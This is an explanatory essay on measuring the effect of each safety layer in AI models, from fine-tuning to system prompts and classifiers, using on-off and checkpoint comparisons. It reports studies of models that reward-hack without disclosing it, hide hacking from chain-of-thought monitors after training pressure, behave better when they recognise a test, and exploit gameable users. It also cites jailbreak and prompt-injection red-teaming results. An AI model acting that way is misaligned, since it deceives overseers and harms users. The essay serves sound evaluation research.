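| Component | A possible test | Layers that could plausibly change it |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Questions with known answers, including common misconceptions | Mainly pretraining data; also fine-tuning, and a system prompt that supplies facts |
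| Admitting uncertainty | Questions that the supplied text cannot answer | Supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization, system prompt |
| Not asserting what the model has reason to think false | The same question asked neutrally and then under pressure to give a wrong answer | Mainly preference optimization; also supervised fine-tuning and system prompt |
| Disclosing its own conduct | A task with a tempting shortcut, and a check on whether the model reports taking it | Supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization, system prompt |

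A model that repeats an error from its training text is inaccurate but not lying. Filtering out unreliable documents might correct the error, but training the model to be candid would not. Preference optimization can improve or damage candor, depending on whether graders reward admitting doubt or guessing confidently. An output classifier could block a false statement if it could check the facts, but blocking can't make the main model more candid.

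Testers should also report the shares of right answers, wrong answers and admissions of uncertainty together, because a model that answers "I don't know" to every question makes no false statements but is useless.

To test whether a model lied, a researcher needs evidence of what the model had reason to think. One source is its answer to the same question in a neutral setting. For software agents, a log of their actions is often better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* includes a test category, "misleading users", that covers whether a model conceals or misrepresents the obstacles that kept it from finishing a task. The tester can compare the obstacle recorded in the log with what the model told the user.

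A model can disclose its bad behaviour more often without behaving any better. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, in *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training by a route the developer did not intend. Their prompts contained cues pointing to wrong answers, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. They fine-tuned a model to acknowledge when such cues influenced it, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded it for following new ones. The model acknowledged the cues 8% of the time at first, 42% after the fine-tuning and 94% after reinforcement learning. Undetected hacks made up 6% of its final responses, compared with 88% for a model that had the reinforcement learning but not the fine-tuning.

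Siegel and Turpin note in *Beyond the Black Box*, their summary of the study, that all the models learned to hack and only the specially trained ones admitted it. The fine-tuning therefore deserves a great deal of credit on a test of disclosure, but little or none on a test of whether the model avoids hacking.

### The Gemini 4 Argon penalty

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes the opposite change. Cheng (2026) quotes the relevant passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. To estimate the effect of training on a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before an answer), Google analysed a small existing training run in which a penalty had reached that reasoning. The run did not produce Argon or any other production model.

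During the run, the features of the model's solutions that Google associates with hacking became 26% more common, while terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and those it didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46.

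In a comparable Google run where the penalty could not act on the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the decline. But this compares only two small runs, and *predicting when rl training breaks chain of thought* notes that earlier studies disagreed about whether reinforcement learning makes written reasoning less useful for monitoring. The size of the effect could be quite different in another model.

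Anthropic has accidentally trained against its models' written reasoning more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that such incidents can make deliberate misbehaviour look unintentional, because the reasoning no longer shows the intention. A researcher who uses written reasoning to measure honesty therefore needs to know whether any training layer acted on that reasoning, and needs a separate record of what the model did.

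### Evaluation awareness

A model may behave well in a safety test because it recognises that it is in one. This is called evaluation awareness, and it offers a rival explanation for an improvement that a layer seems to have caused. Take a model that acts safely 95% of the time when it recognises a test and 70% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 20% of the test scenarios, its score is

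0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 70% = 75%.

If further training raises recognition to 80% and changes nothing else, the score becomes 90%. In ordinary use, where the model sees no sign of a test, it still acts safely only 70% of the time.

Apollo Research and OpenAI examined this possibility in their 2025 study of training against scheming, or covertly pursuing goals that the developer does not want. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, o3 and o4-mini often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the safety training made such remarks more common. The models took more covert actions when the researchers removed signs of test awareness from the reasoning, and fewer when they added them.

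Because the researchers directly changed the model's awareness of being tested, the result is stronger evidence than a correlation between remarks about tests and good behaviour. It suggests that some of the training's apparent benefit, though not necessarily all of it, could have come from the model recognising tests more often.

Editing the written reasoning also can't remove a model's unwritten awareness that it is being tested. The same article describes an Anthropic tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. In 10 of 16 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool's estimate of test recognition was above 5%, while written recognition was near zero in most of them. The tool's descriptions may be wrong, because its training rewards text from which a second program can reconstruct the internal activity, whether or not the text is true.

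Apollo Research and OpenAI published a follow-up, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, in March 2026. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report that awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. "Metagaming" here roughly means that a model reasons about how it is being tested or graded.

A later OpenAI study shows that this reasoning can also make a model look worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar situations during real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The models mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. All six respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

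The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain part of this. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it concerned respect for warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it concerned resistance to malicious instructions, which would call for ignoring the warning. The scenarios that led to wrong guesses may also have differed in other ways, and Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could only approximately match test cases to real ones.

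OpenAI adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. A test can therefore rank models usefully even if its estimates of how often each will misbehave are wrong. The ranking is less reliable when the models differ in how well they recognize tests, as they often do from one release to the next. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi describes Argon's evaluation awareness as much higher and the evidence on its effects as mixed. A comparison of two layers is less reliable for the same reason if one of them makes the model better at recognizing tests.

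### Effects on behaviour nobody targeted

A layer can also change behaviour its designers did not mean to change. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) call this entanglement in *STEERINGSAFETY*. They studied steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs, usually without further training. They applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, each time targeting one of three behaviours: answering harmful requests, hallucination (making unsupported or contradictory statements) or social bias. They then measured the effects on 17 datasets covering seven areas of behaviour.

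They define entanglement as

E = √[(1/n) Σ (yᵢ′ − yᵢ)²],

where n is the number of datasets outside the targeted area, and yᵢ and yᵢ′ are the scores on dataset i before and after steering. Squaring the changes stops gains and losses from cancelling. If one score rises by 10 points and another falls by 10, the average change is zero but E is 10 points.

Steering the models to answer harmful requests also made them more likely to agree uncritically with users. One attempt to reduce hallucination in Llama left it partially jailbroken, more biased and worse at moral judgments. Steering against hallucination also moved Gemma's political answers left and Llama's right. In Llama and Qwen, one method that removed refusals also made the models less likely to distort an opinion when asked to rephrase it, so one kind of honesty improved as safety got worse. Scores on reasoning tests hardly changed.

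Steering is not one of the five layers, and these models are small, so the effect sizes may not carry over to a frontier stack. But Siu and colleagues cite earlier findings that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safety and that reinforcement learning from human feedback can reduce truthfulness. If a developer adds an honesty layer and a refusal layer in the same release, some of the change in refusals may come from the honesty layer. The developer would miss this if they tested each layer only on the behaviour it was meant to improve.

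### A minimum set of measurements

To compare two configurations of a stack, a tester needs at least the following, with the same requests and the same grading rules for both:

- Harmful requests, with several answers to each, sorted into the five results both before and after the classifier acts. The tester should also count severe harmful answers per 1,000 requests.
- Benign requests on the same subjects. The Claude versions in the previous section differed only on these, so a test with only dangerous requests would have missed the change.
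- A separate test of relevant knowledge, with brief fine-tuning where access allows, to distinguish ignorance from unwillingness.
- Scores for all four components of honesty, even if the layer concerns only refusals. Tests of disclosure need an independent record of what the model did.
- An estimate of how often the model recognises the test under each configuration, and a comparison with real use where possible.
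- Held-out tests, made of requests that nobody used to train or adjust the layer.

Human reviewers should check a sample of the automatic grades, preferably without knowing which configuration produced each answer. Yuan and colleagues did this by hiding the models' identities and showing each pair of answers in random order.

Held-out tests should include new kinds of situation as well as new wording, since training on scenarios like the test can raise a score without changing much else. Turpin and colleagues kept the cues used in reinforcement learning out of the earlier fine-tuning, so their model could not have reached its high rate of disclosure just by memorising cues from that stage.

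## Turning system prompts and classifiers on and off

System prompts and output classifiers are the easiest layers to test, because a developer can switch them off without retraining anything. The same model answers the same requests in every configuration, so neither data filtering nor fine-tuning can explain a difference in the results.

### How to run the comparison

The tester sends each request several times through each of four setups, with the system prompt on or off and the classifiers on or off. The tester keeps everything else the same, including the checkpoint, the model's tools and its reasoning settings.

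A company's system prompt usually contains more than safety instructions, such as guidance on tone or facts about the product, so deleting the whole prompt changes several things at once. Removing only the safety instructions is cleaner. The model then has to generate new answers, because the prompt affects what it writes.

An output classifier doesn't change the model's answer, so the tester can save each answer and run the classifier on it afterwards. The tester then has results with and without the classifier from the same set of answers. Tests have to run live when a block changes what happens next, for example if the user rewords a blocked request or a software agent tries another route.

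Because every configuration receives the same requests, the tester should compare the results request by request. Of n requests, let b be the number that end in harm only when the layer is off, and c the number that end in harm only when it is on. The layer's effect and its approximate standard error are

(b − c)/n and √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n.

In a hypothetical test, 1,000 requests are each run with and without the safety instructions. Of these, 20 end in harm both times, 40 only without the instructions, and 15 only with them. The instructions reduce harm from 6% to 3.5%, a drop of 2.5 percentage points. The standard error is 0.74 points, so the true effect is probably between 1.1 and 3.9 points. Treating the two sets of results as independent samples would raise the standard error to 0.95 points. Comparing the results for each request also identifies the 15 that went worse with the instructions,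 which can't be seen from the totals.

Some of those 15 may be due to chance, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. Sampling several answers to each request helps to settle this. The tester calculates the share of harmful answers to each request in each configuration, then averages the differences between configurations across requests. With five answers to each of 1,000 requests, the sample size for estimating uncertainty is still 1,000, not 5,000.

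The tester should also check that each layer was running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these classifiers, to April 2026. Anyone who used those chats as the "on" condition would have found that the classifiers had no effect. The tester can catch this error by including a few requests that the layer should always stop. Weidener and colleagues included 15 prompts that every model should refuse, and three of their 19 models did not refuse even these.

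Besides the model's answer and the final response, the log should show which component acted and which version of each was running.

### Why the log is not credit

Suppose the model refuses 950 of 1,000 harmful requests and the classifier blocks 45 of the other 50. In the log, the classifier blocks only 4.5% of the requests. But if the same classifier ran behind a model trained without refusals, it might block 900 of the 1,000.

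| Harmful requests stopped, out of 1,000 | Model's refusals | Output classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Count in the log | 950 | 45 |
| Added-alone effect | 950 | 900 |
| Removal effect | 95 | 45 |

Without refusals, 100 requests would get through instead of 5, so the model's removal effect is 95. In the log, masking makes the model look about 21 times as important as the classifier, but their removal effects differ by a factor of about two.

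The figure of 900 can't come from the log, because an output classifier can't be scored on harmful answers that the model never wrote. The classifier blocked 90% of the harmful answers it received, but the 50 requests behind those answers had already got past the model and may be unusually well disguised. The classifier might do better on the other 950, or worse on subjects where the model is strict.

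The developer can obtain such answers from a "helpful-only" model, a version with little or no safety training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes using one to measure how well the model could run a covert influence campaign, a task the finished model refuses. Running the classifier on a helpful-only model's answers would estimate the classifier's added-alone effect. However, the helpful-only model has different weights, so this is no longer a simple on-off test, and its answers may be more openly harmful than those an attacker could get from the finished model.

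### Constitutional Classifiers and their successor

Anthropic ran an on-off test of this kind on its Constitutional Classifiers, introduced in early 2025, which check what users send and what the model writes. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what to allow. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that jailbreak attempts succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them, so the model alone stopped 14% of attempts.

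The classifiers' removal effect was therefore 81.6 percentage points. Anthropic also says the classifiers blocked 95% of the attacks that might otherwise have got past the model's training, which is 81.6 divided by 86. This figure is close to the 95.6% of attacks blocked in total only because the model alone stopped just 14%. If the model had stopped 80% and the total had still been 95.6%, the classifiers would have caught 78% of the attacks that got past it.

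The effect was so large partly because the test consisted of jailbreaks, which people write to defeat a model's training. A model might refuse 95% of plainer requests by itself, so a classifier could add at most 5 points. The test provides strong evidence about deliberate attacks but little about how much the classifiers add on ordinary traffic.

These classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. Their 2026 successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, uses two stages to reduce both. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity and needs little computation, screens every exchange. Anything suspicious goes to a more powerful classifier that reads the user's message and the answer together, and the system then combines the outputs of the probe and this classifier to make a decision. Anthropic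 puts the extra computation at about 1%. In a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, made 198,000 attempts on the new system over more than 1,700 hours. They found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak (a single strategy that works across many queries). An earlier bug bounty on the first generation had found one universal jailbreak. The results suggest that the new system is very hard to beat, but they do not measure its removal effect, because there is no matching figure for the same attackers with the classifiers off. One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is also not comparable to the earlier 4.4%, since the two tests count different things.

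The probe also depends on the main model, because it reads that model's internal activity. A developer therefore can't measure the probe's added-alone effect simply by moving it to a helpful-only model. The further training that separates the two models may have changed the patterns the probe looks for.

Any such result also depends on who is attacking. In 2026, Anthropic compared an automated red-teaming system with the people who entered its bug bounties, using the same eight questions and three generations of its biological-weapons classifiers. The automated system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 pairings and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks or months. A classifier's measured effect could shrink as attackers improve, even if the classifier stays the same, so a developer should report what kind of attacker it used and for how long.

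Testers also need to grade the answers that get past the classifier. Anthropic found that some jailbreaks reduced the model's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to as low as 32%. An attacker who gets past the classifier may therefore receive worse help than an unguarded model would give.

### With and without safeguards in system cards

The Opus 5 system card, from July 2026, reports many tests both through the API without a system prompt and on claude.ai with a nearly final version of its system prompt. Anthropic left its production classifiers off in both settings.

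| Claude Opus 5 | API, no system prompt | claude.ai, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests that got no harmful help | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Appropriate conduct in long conversations: child safety | 86% | 99% |
| Appropriate conduct in long conversations: suicide and self-harm | 69% | 90% |
| Appropriate conduct in long conversations: elections | 91% | 91% |

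On single requests, the share of harmful answers fell about 60%, from 3.66% to 1.46%, while mistaken refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points. The system prompt seems to have helped a great deal in conversations about self-harm and not at all in those about elections, so a single number can't summarize its effect. Before the release, Anthropic had revised the prompt to fix weaknesses its testers had found in conversations about self-harm and eating disorders. If the revisions drew on the same test conversations, the gain on self-harm may be larger than it would be on new conversations.

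The two settings also differ in their use of extended reasoning. The API scores combine results with it on and off, whereas Opus 5 always uses it on claude.ai, so some of the 2.2-point gain on single requests could come from the reasoning. Claude Fable 5 probably offers a cleaner comparison, since its underlying model seems to run only with extended reasoning on. Its score rose from 96.94% to 98.51%, a gain of about 1.6 points. Claude Mythos 5, the same model under another name, scored 97.09% on the API. Their API scores differ by 0.15 points, which is within the margin of error and gives an idea of how much scores vary by chance.

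Anthropic also switched protections on and off in tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. In coding tests, the protection was a set of probes that inspect such material before the model acts on it. In browser tests, it was "auto mode", which adds a classifier that can block the agent's actions. The table gives the share of attack attempts that succeeded with extended reasoning on.

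| | Coding, no safeguards | Coding, probes on | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 3.70% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 0.93% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 29.7% | 0% |

The browser tests are a real example of worlds A and B, described earlier. Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 both score 0% with protections on, but removing auto mode raises the score by only 0.93 percentage points for Sonnet 5, compared with 29.7 for Mythos 5.

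Each 0% success rate comes from 1,290 attempts, ten in each of 129 scenarios. Even if the attempts were independent, a true success rate of up to about 0.2% would be compatible with seeing no successes, and ten attempts at the same scenario are unlikely to be independent.

Anthropic says that auto mode's two parts fail independently, because the probes check what comes in and the classifier checks what goes out. That is plausible, but two checks can miss many of the same cases, as Yang's tests of AI judges showed. The browser results include only both parts off and both parts on. Testing the claim would also require results with each part on alone.

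Switching on a safeguard can also make some scores worse. When Opus 5's classifiers flag a request, they may end the conversation or pass the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. This fallback adds a sixth possible outcome to the five in the previous section. Anthropic repeated its automated audit of the model's behaviour with these measures on. The full system did slightly worse than Opus 5 alone in some areas, including willingness to help with prohibited cyberattacks, because Opus 4.8 is a little more willing to help than Opus 5.

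Anthropic still considers the full system safer, because Opus 4.8 is less capable and its help is less useful to an attacker. The argument is reasonable, but the audit can't confirm it, because at such low scores it mostly measures how willing a model is to help rather than how much harm that help could do. Testing the argument would require grading how useful the harmful answers are in both configurations.

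Other system cards show why readers need to know which configuration produced a score. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests without safeguards, but that the two were about equal when safeguards were on. Someone who saw only the results with safeguards would have missed the increase in ability. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that, when tested as an agent, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. That test left out the production safeguards, so it gives good reason to worry about the model's own refusals but does not show how often the product would help an attacker.

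Some of Anthropic's releases allow something close to an on-off experiment. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model, with additional safeguards in Fable. Sending the same prompts to both would measure the effect of the extra safeguards, but not the total effect of all safeguards, because Mythos may have some of its own. Outsiders also need permission to use Mythos. Organisations can apply for access to the latest version through programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

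### Comparing products from different companies

Comparisons between companies' models often mix configurations. In a prompt-injection test that Anthropic built with Gray Swan and others, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have included them. Extra safeguards therefore can't explain Claude's lead here, but they could easily distort a closer result.

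The same difficulty affects the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, which a benchmarking company launched on December 1, 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes the index as a combination of five evaluations, one of which tests whether refusals hold up under common attack techniques. The score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered, with more weight on the refusals. The harmless requests concern the same types of harm, so a model can't score well by refusing everything on a sensitive subject. The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out areas such as bias and manipulation, where the right response is more a matter of judgment.

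The company tests closed models through their makers' services and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, to simulate what a motivated attacker could reach. The launch article also distinguishes refusals by the model itself from API refusals, which come from the service around the model and so don't occur when an open model runs locally.

This split is useful, but like any other log, it is subject to masking. If a service screens requests before they reach the model, a high share of API refusals may hide the fact that the model would have refused the same requests.

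Suppose a closed model refuses 70 of 100 harmful requests by itself and its maker's filter stops another 25, while an open model refuses 85. The closed product stops 95 requests to the open model's 85, although the open model's own training is more effective. The index can fairly compare closed products with each other as services, and open models with each other as bare models. If it ranks a closed product above an open model, an attacker would get less harmful help from the closed one as each is available today, but this doesn't show that the closed model was trained better. The order might reverse if a business put its own classifier in front of the open model.

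### Fable 5 and its fallback

An outside tester can compare two configurations only if they know which one produced each answer. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, made this difficult. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that classifiers screened each prompt before it reached the model. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged prompt went to Opus 4.8 instead. The API returned a refusal unless the tester had chosen to have flagged prompts sent to Opus 4.8.

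Anthropic had announced this fallback and said it would tell users when it happened. But Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, recorded the switch as a separate event in its logs, not in the text of the answer. A tester who saved only the answers would have attributed some of Opus 4.8's work to Fable 5.

Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. But benchmarks contain more questions on sensitive subjects, and Artificial Analysis recorded fallback on roughly 8% of tasks in its general ability test and included the fallback answers in Fable 5's score.

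The effect was much larger on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Vals AI, another testing company, reported 93.18% accuracy when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5's classifiers had refused, and 55.56% when those refusals counted as failures. Opus 4.8's correct answers account for the 37.62-point difference. Fable 5's own accuracy on the full set could be anywhere from 55.56% to nearly 100%, because nobody saw its answers to the flagged questions.

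On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled entirely by itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards brought in Opus 4.8. This 5.2-point gap doesn't show how much fallback lowers the pass rate, because the tasks the classifiers diverted may have been harder. Measuring the effect of fallback would require running the same tasks with it on and off.

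According to the original system card, quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), another safeguard would make Fable 5 less effective on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, without showing users when this happened. The methods included altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity, and lightweight fine-tuning. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, but researchers who test or study language models were more likely than most users to be affected.

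Hidden steering or fine-tuning would have undermined an on-off test more than fallback would, because both change how the model itself works. A tester could no longer assume the same model was answering throughout. A weak answer might have come from the model's limits, its training or the hidden safeguard, and the tester's log would have been the same in each case.

Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that Anthropic gave way to critics the day after the release and moved these requests to visible fallback as well. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 records the revision on June 11. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic called the hidden safeguards "the wrong tradeoff". It also warned that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so it would have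 to accept more false alarms for a time. Attackers can learn whether an attempt has failed from the same signal that honest testers use to identify which layer acted. Giving approved auditors a private log would avoid some of this conflict.

Results for Fable 5 also went out of date quickly. Understanding AI's reporter found that the question "What is protein?" triggered fallback one day and got a normal answer soon afterwards. Anthropic then withdrew the model. It returned around July 1 with a new classifier that blocked one known jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). In August, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Fable 5 thus had at least three different safety stacks within about two months, so a test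 result needs a date to show which stack was tested.

In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. The drop can't confirm this, because it could reflect fewer false alarms, more missed attacks or a change in what people asked. Anthropic or an auditor could check by running both versions' classifiers on the same saved set of harmful and harmless requests.

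## Comparing checkpoints before and after each stage of fine-tuning

A tester cannot switch off fine-tuning the way they can a classifier, because fine-tuning changes the model's parameters. The closest substitute is a checkpoint from before the stage began. If the tester runs the same requests through the checkpoints from before and after a stage, the difference in responses shows how that stage changed that model, given the effects of earlier stages.

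### What the comparison estimates

The OLMo models suit this kind of test because their developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes checkpoints from the intermediate stages. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 3 7B, which has an Instruct branch and a Think branch that start from the same base model. The Think branch learns to reason at length before answering. The table gives the share of final answers that an automatic judge rated unsafe on two sets of harmful requests.

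| Unsafe answers | Base model | After SFT | After SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, SORRY-Bench | 39.0% | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| Instruct, AILuminate | 35.4% | 4.8% | 9.8% |
| Think, SORRY-Bench | 39.0% | 8.9% | 7.6% |
| Think, AILuminate | 35.4% | 13.8% | 15.3% |

On AILuminate, SFT cut the Instruct branch's unsafe answers by 30.6 points, and the two later stages together added back 5.0 points. DPO raised the unsafe rate in both branches, and the reinforcement learning that followed lowered it again on SORRY-Bench. Someone who compared only the base and final Instruct models on AILuminate would see a fall of 25.6 points and might wrongly credit preference optimization with part of it.

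Latif and colleagues warn against treating the gap between the branches as the effect of reasoning training, because the branches also differ in data and objectives. Comparisons within a branch avoid that problem, but the researchers sampled only one answer per request.

However, a training stage includes more than its safety layer. Switching off the SFT layer would remove only the safety examples, but a base model has had no fine-tuning at all, so the 30.6 points include whatever the model gained from learning to act as an assistant.

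The effect also depends on what the examples contain. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) compared models before and after further training on various tasks. SFT made their answers significantly more harmful, although it had improved safety in OLMo 3. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks such as whether an answer is correct, made almost no difference.

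### Why order matters

Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it writes itself. In GRPO, a common version, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. An answer the model never writes can't earn a reward, so the earlier stages determine which answers reinforcement learning can reward.

Geodesic's *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* sets out the mathematics for a simplified model that chooses among a few fixed actions. Let πₐ be the probability of action a, rₐ its reward and r̄ the model's average reward. Each action has a score that sets its probability, and a training step changes that score in proportion to

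πₐ(rₐ − r̄).

Suppose that refusing a harmful request earns 1 and complying earns 0. The average reward is then the probability of refusing, π, and the push towards refusal is π(1 − π). This push is 0.25 for a model that refuses half the time and 0.0099, about 25 times smaller, for one that refuses 1% of the time. Sampling slows learning further. If the second model writes eight answers to a prompt, there is a 92% chance that all eight comply, in which case they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

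A model's initial behavior does not always determine the outcome of training. In one of Geodesic's examples, honest work earns an average reward of 0.8, because the model can solve only 80% of tasks, while cheating always earns 1. A model that starts out rarely cheating learns to work honestly, but shifts to cheating if training continues long enough. Geodesic cautions that its toy models do not prove that language models behave this way.

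*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows a similar selection effect in a language model. The starting model had two policies, or ways of responding, called Alice and Bob. Reinforcement learning on one set of questions pushed the model towards using only the Bob policy. Its accuracy rose on that set but fell to 0% on another set with the same underlying questions. The researchers conclude that the model had not lost the ability to answer them, and that reinforcement learning had selected one of the policies it already had.

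The effect of DPO also depends on the starting checkpoint, even though DPO trains on fixed pairs of answers rather than the model's own samples. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to use DPO to teach refusal to a small Brazilian-Portuguese model that had not yet had any safety SFT. None reduced the model's compliance with harmful requests. In one attempt, the training scores were nearly perfect, yet the model refused none of 16 new harmful requests. It had learned to rank a refusal above a harmful answer when given both, but not to start a refusal on its own. A before-and-after comparison would have shown no safety effect from this DPO stage, though the same stage might have had one after safety SFT.

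Two checkpoints with the same test scores can respond differently to the next stage. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained copies of an early checkpoint of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 500 million more tokens, using different text for each copy, and then gave every copy the same SFT. A copy trained on safety text and a copy trained on web text scored within about a point of each other on refusals, instruction following and general ability.

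| Points of refusal lost in the next stage | Web text | Safety text |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on preferences for helpful answers | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task | 16.9 | 6.1 |

DPO's effect on refusals was 8 points larger in one copy than in the other, even though the algorithm and preference data were the same. Both copies learned the arithmetic equally well, so the difference was not due to the training having less effect on the safety-text copy overall.

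The extra refusals did not clearly make the model safer. The safety-text copy also refused more harmless requests, and a harmful-content classifier showed at most a weak difference between the copies. Refusal and harmfulness are different measures, which may also explain why Lu and colleagues found that models refused much less after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, while *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* found almost no change in harmfulness. The difference between the copies shrank to about half a point when the 500 million tokens followed 4 trillion others instead of 49 billion.

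### Safety training as a buffer

If reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model already does, earlier safety training might protect the model against a bad reward. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) tested this with simulated users in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. In the Therapy Talk environment, the model acts as a life coach for users with problems such as a temptation to use drugs, and the reward is the user's predicted satisfaction. Half of the users are "gameable", meaning they may be more satisfied if the model encourages the harmful behaviour.

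One study used GRPO to train 11 instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, then measured how much more each model encouraged harm with gameable users than with other users. The difference was smaller in larger models, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm. To test whether size alone explained this, the researchers gave the same training to two base models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B. Both learned to exploit gameable users about as much as the smallest instruction-tuned models did, while instruction-tuned models of the same size showed little or no exploitation.

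The same reinforcement learning did much more harm when it followed pretraining directly than when it followed instruction tuning. Eshuijs and colleagues attribute the difference to safety training, which makes harmful answers rare and so leaves few of them to reinforce. They also found that a model could earn a high reward safely, for example by asking the user questions. Having a safe option probably matters a great deal, because reinforcement learning would push harder against the safety training if only harmful answers scored well.

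The evidence for the buffer comes from only two pairs of models in one environment. The two models in each pair also differ by all of the instruction tuning, including the parts unrelated to safety. In the two other environments, larger models exploited users more, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.72. The researchers did not train base models in those environments.

Testing the models before reinforcement learning would not have shown which ones had a strong buffer. The Qwen1.5 chat models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all started with no measurable exploitation of gameable users. The 4-billion model's exploitation stayed at that level for the first half of training, then rose sharply and ended higher than that of the two smallest models.

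### The Gemini finding

In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team fine-tuned pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares these SFT-only models with the production versions, which had also been through later stages, including reinforcement learning.

The tests covered several kinds of behaviour:

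- Alignment: single-prompt dilemmas in which the model can make a wrong decision, with a count of how often it recognised the test, and a published benchmark called ODCV.
- Safety: unsafe answers to harmful requests, and refusals of harmless requests that look harmful.
- Reward hacking: a coding task in which the model has to speed up an algorithm and can cheat instead.
- Ordinary use: 50,000 anonymised user prompts, with automatic graders looking for unwanted behaviour.

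Google DeepMind reports that the SFT-only and production models' scores were "remarkably similar" across the tests. It published the scores only as bar charts with 95% confidence intervals, so the remaining differences are hard to state precisely. The team, which had not expected this result, concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and SFT together, and that SFT is a good place to intervene. It warned against extending the claim to other model families and said future versions of Gemini might differ. It also noted that many of the automatic graders' detections in the user prompts were probably false positives.

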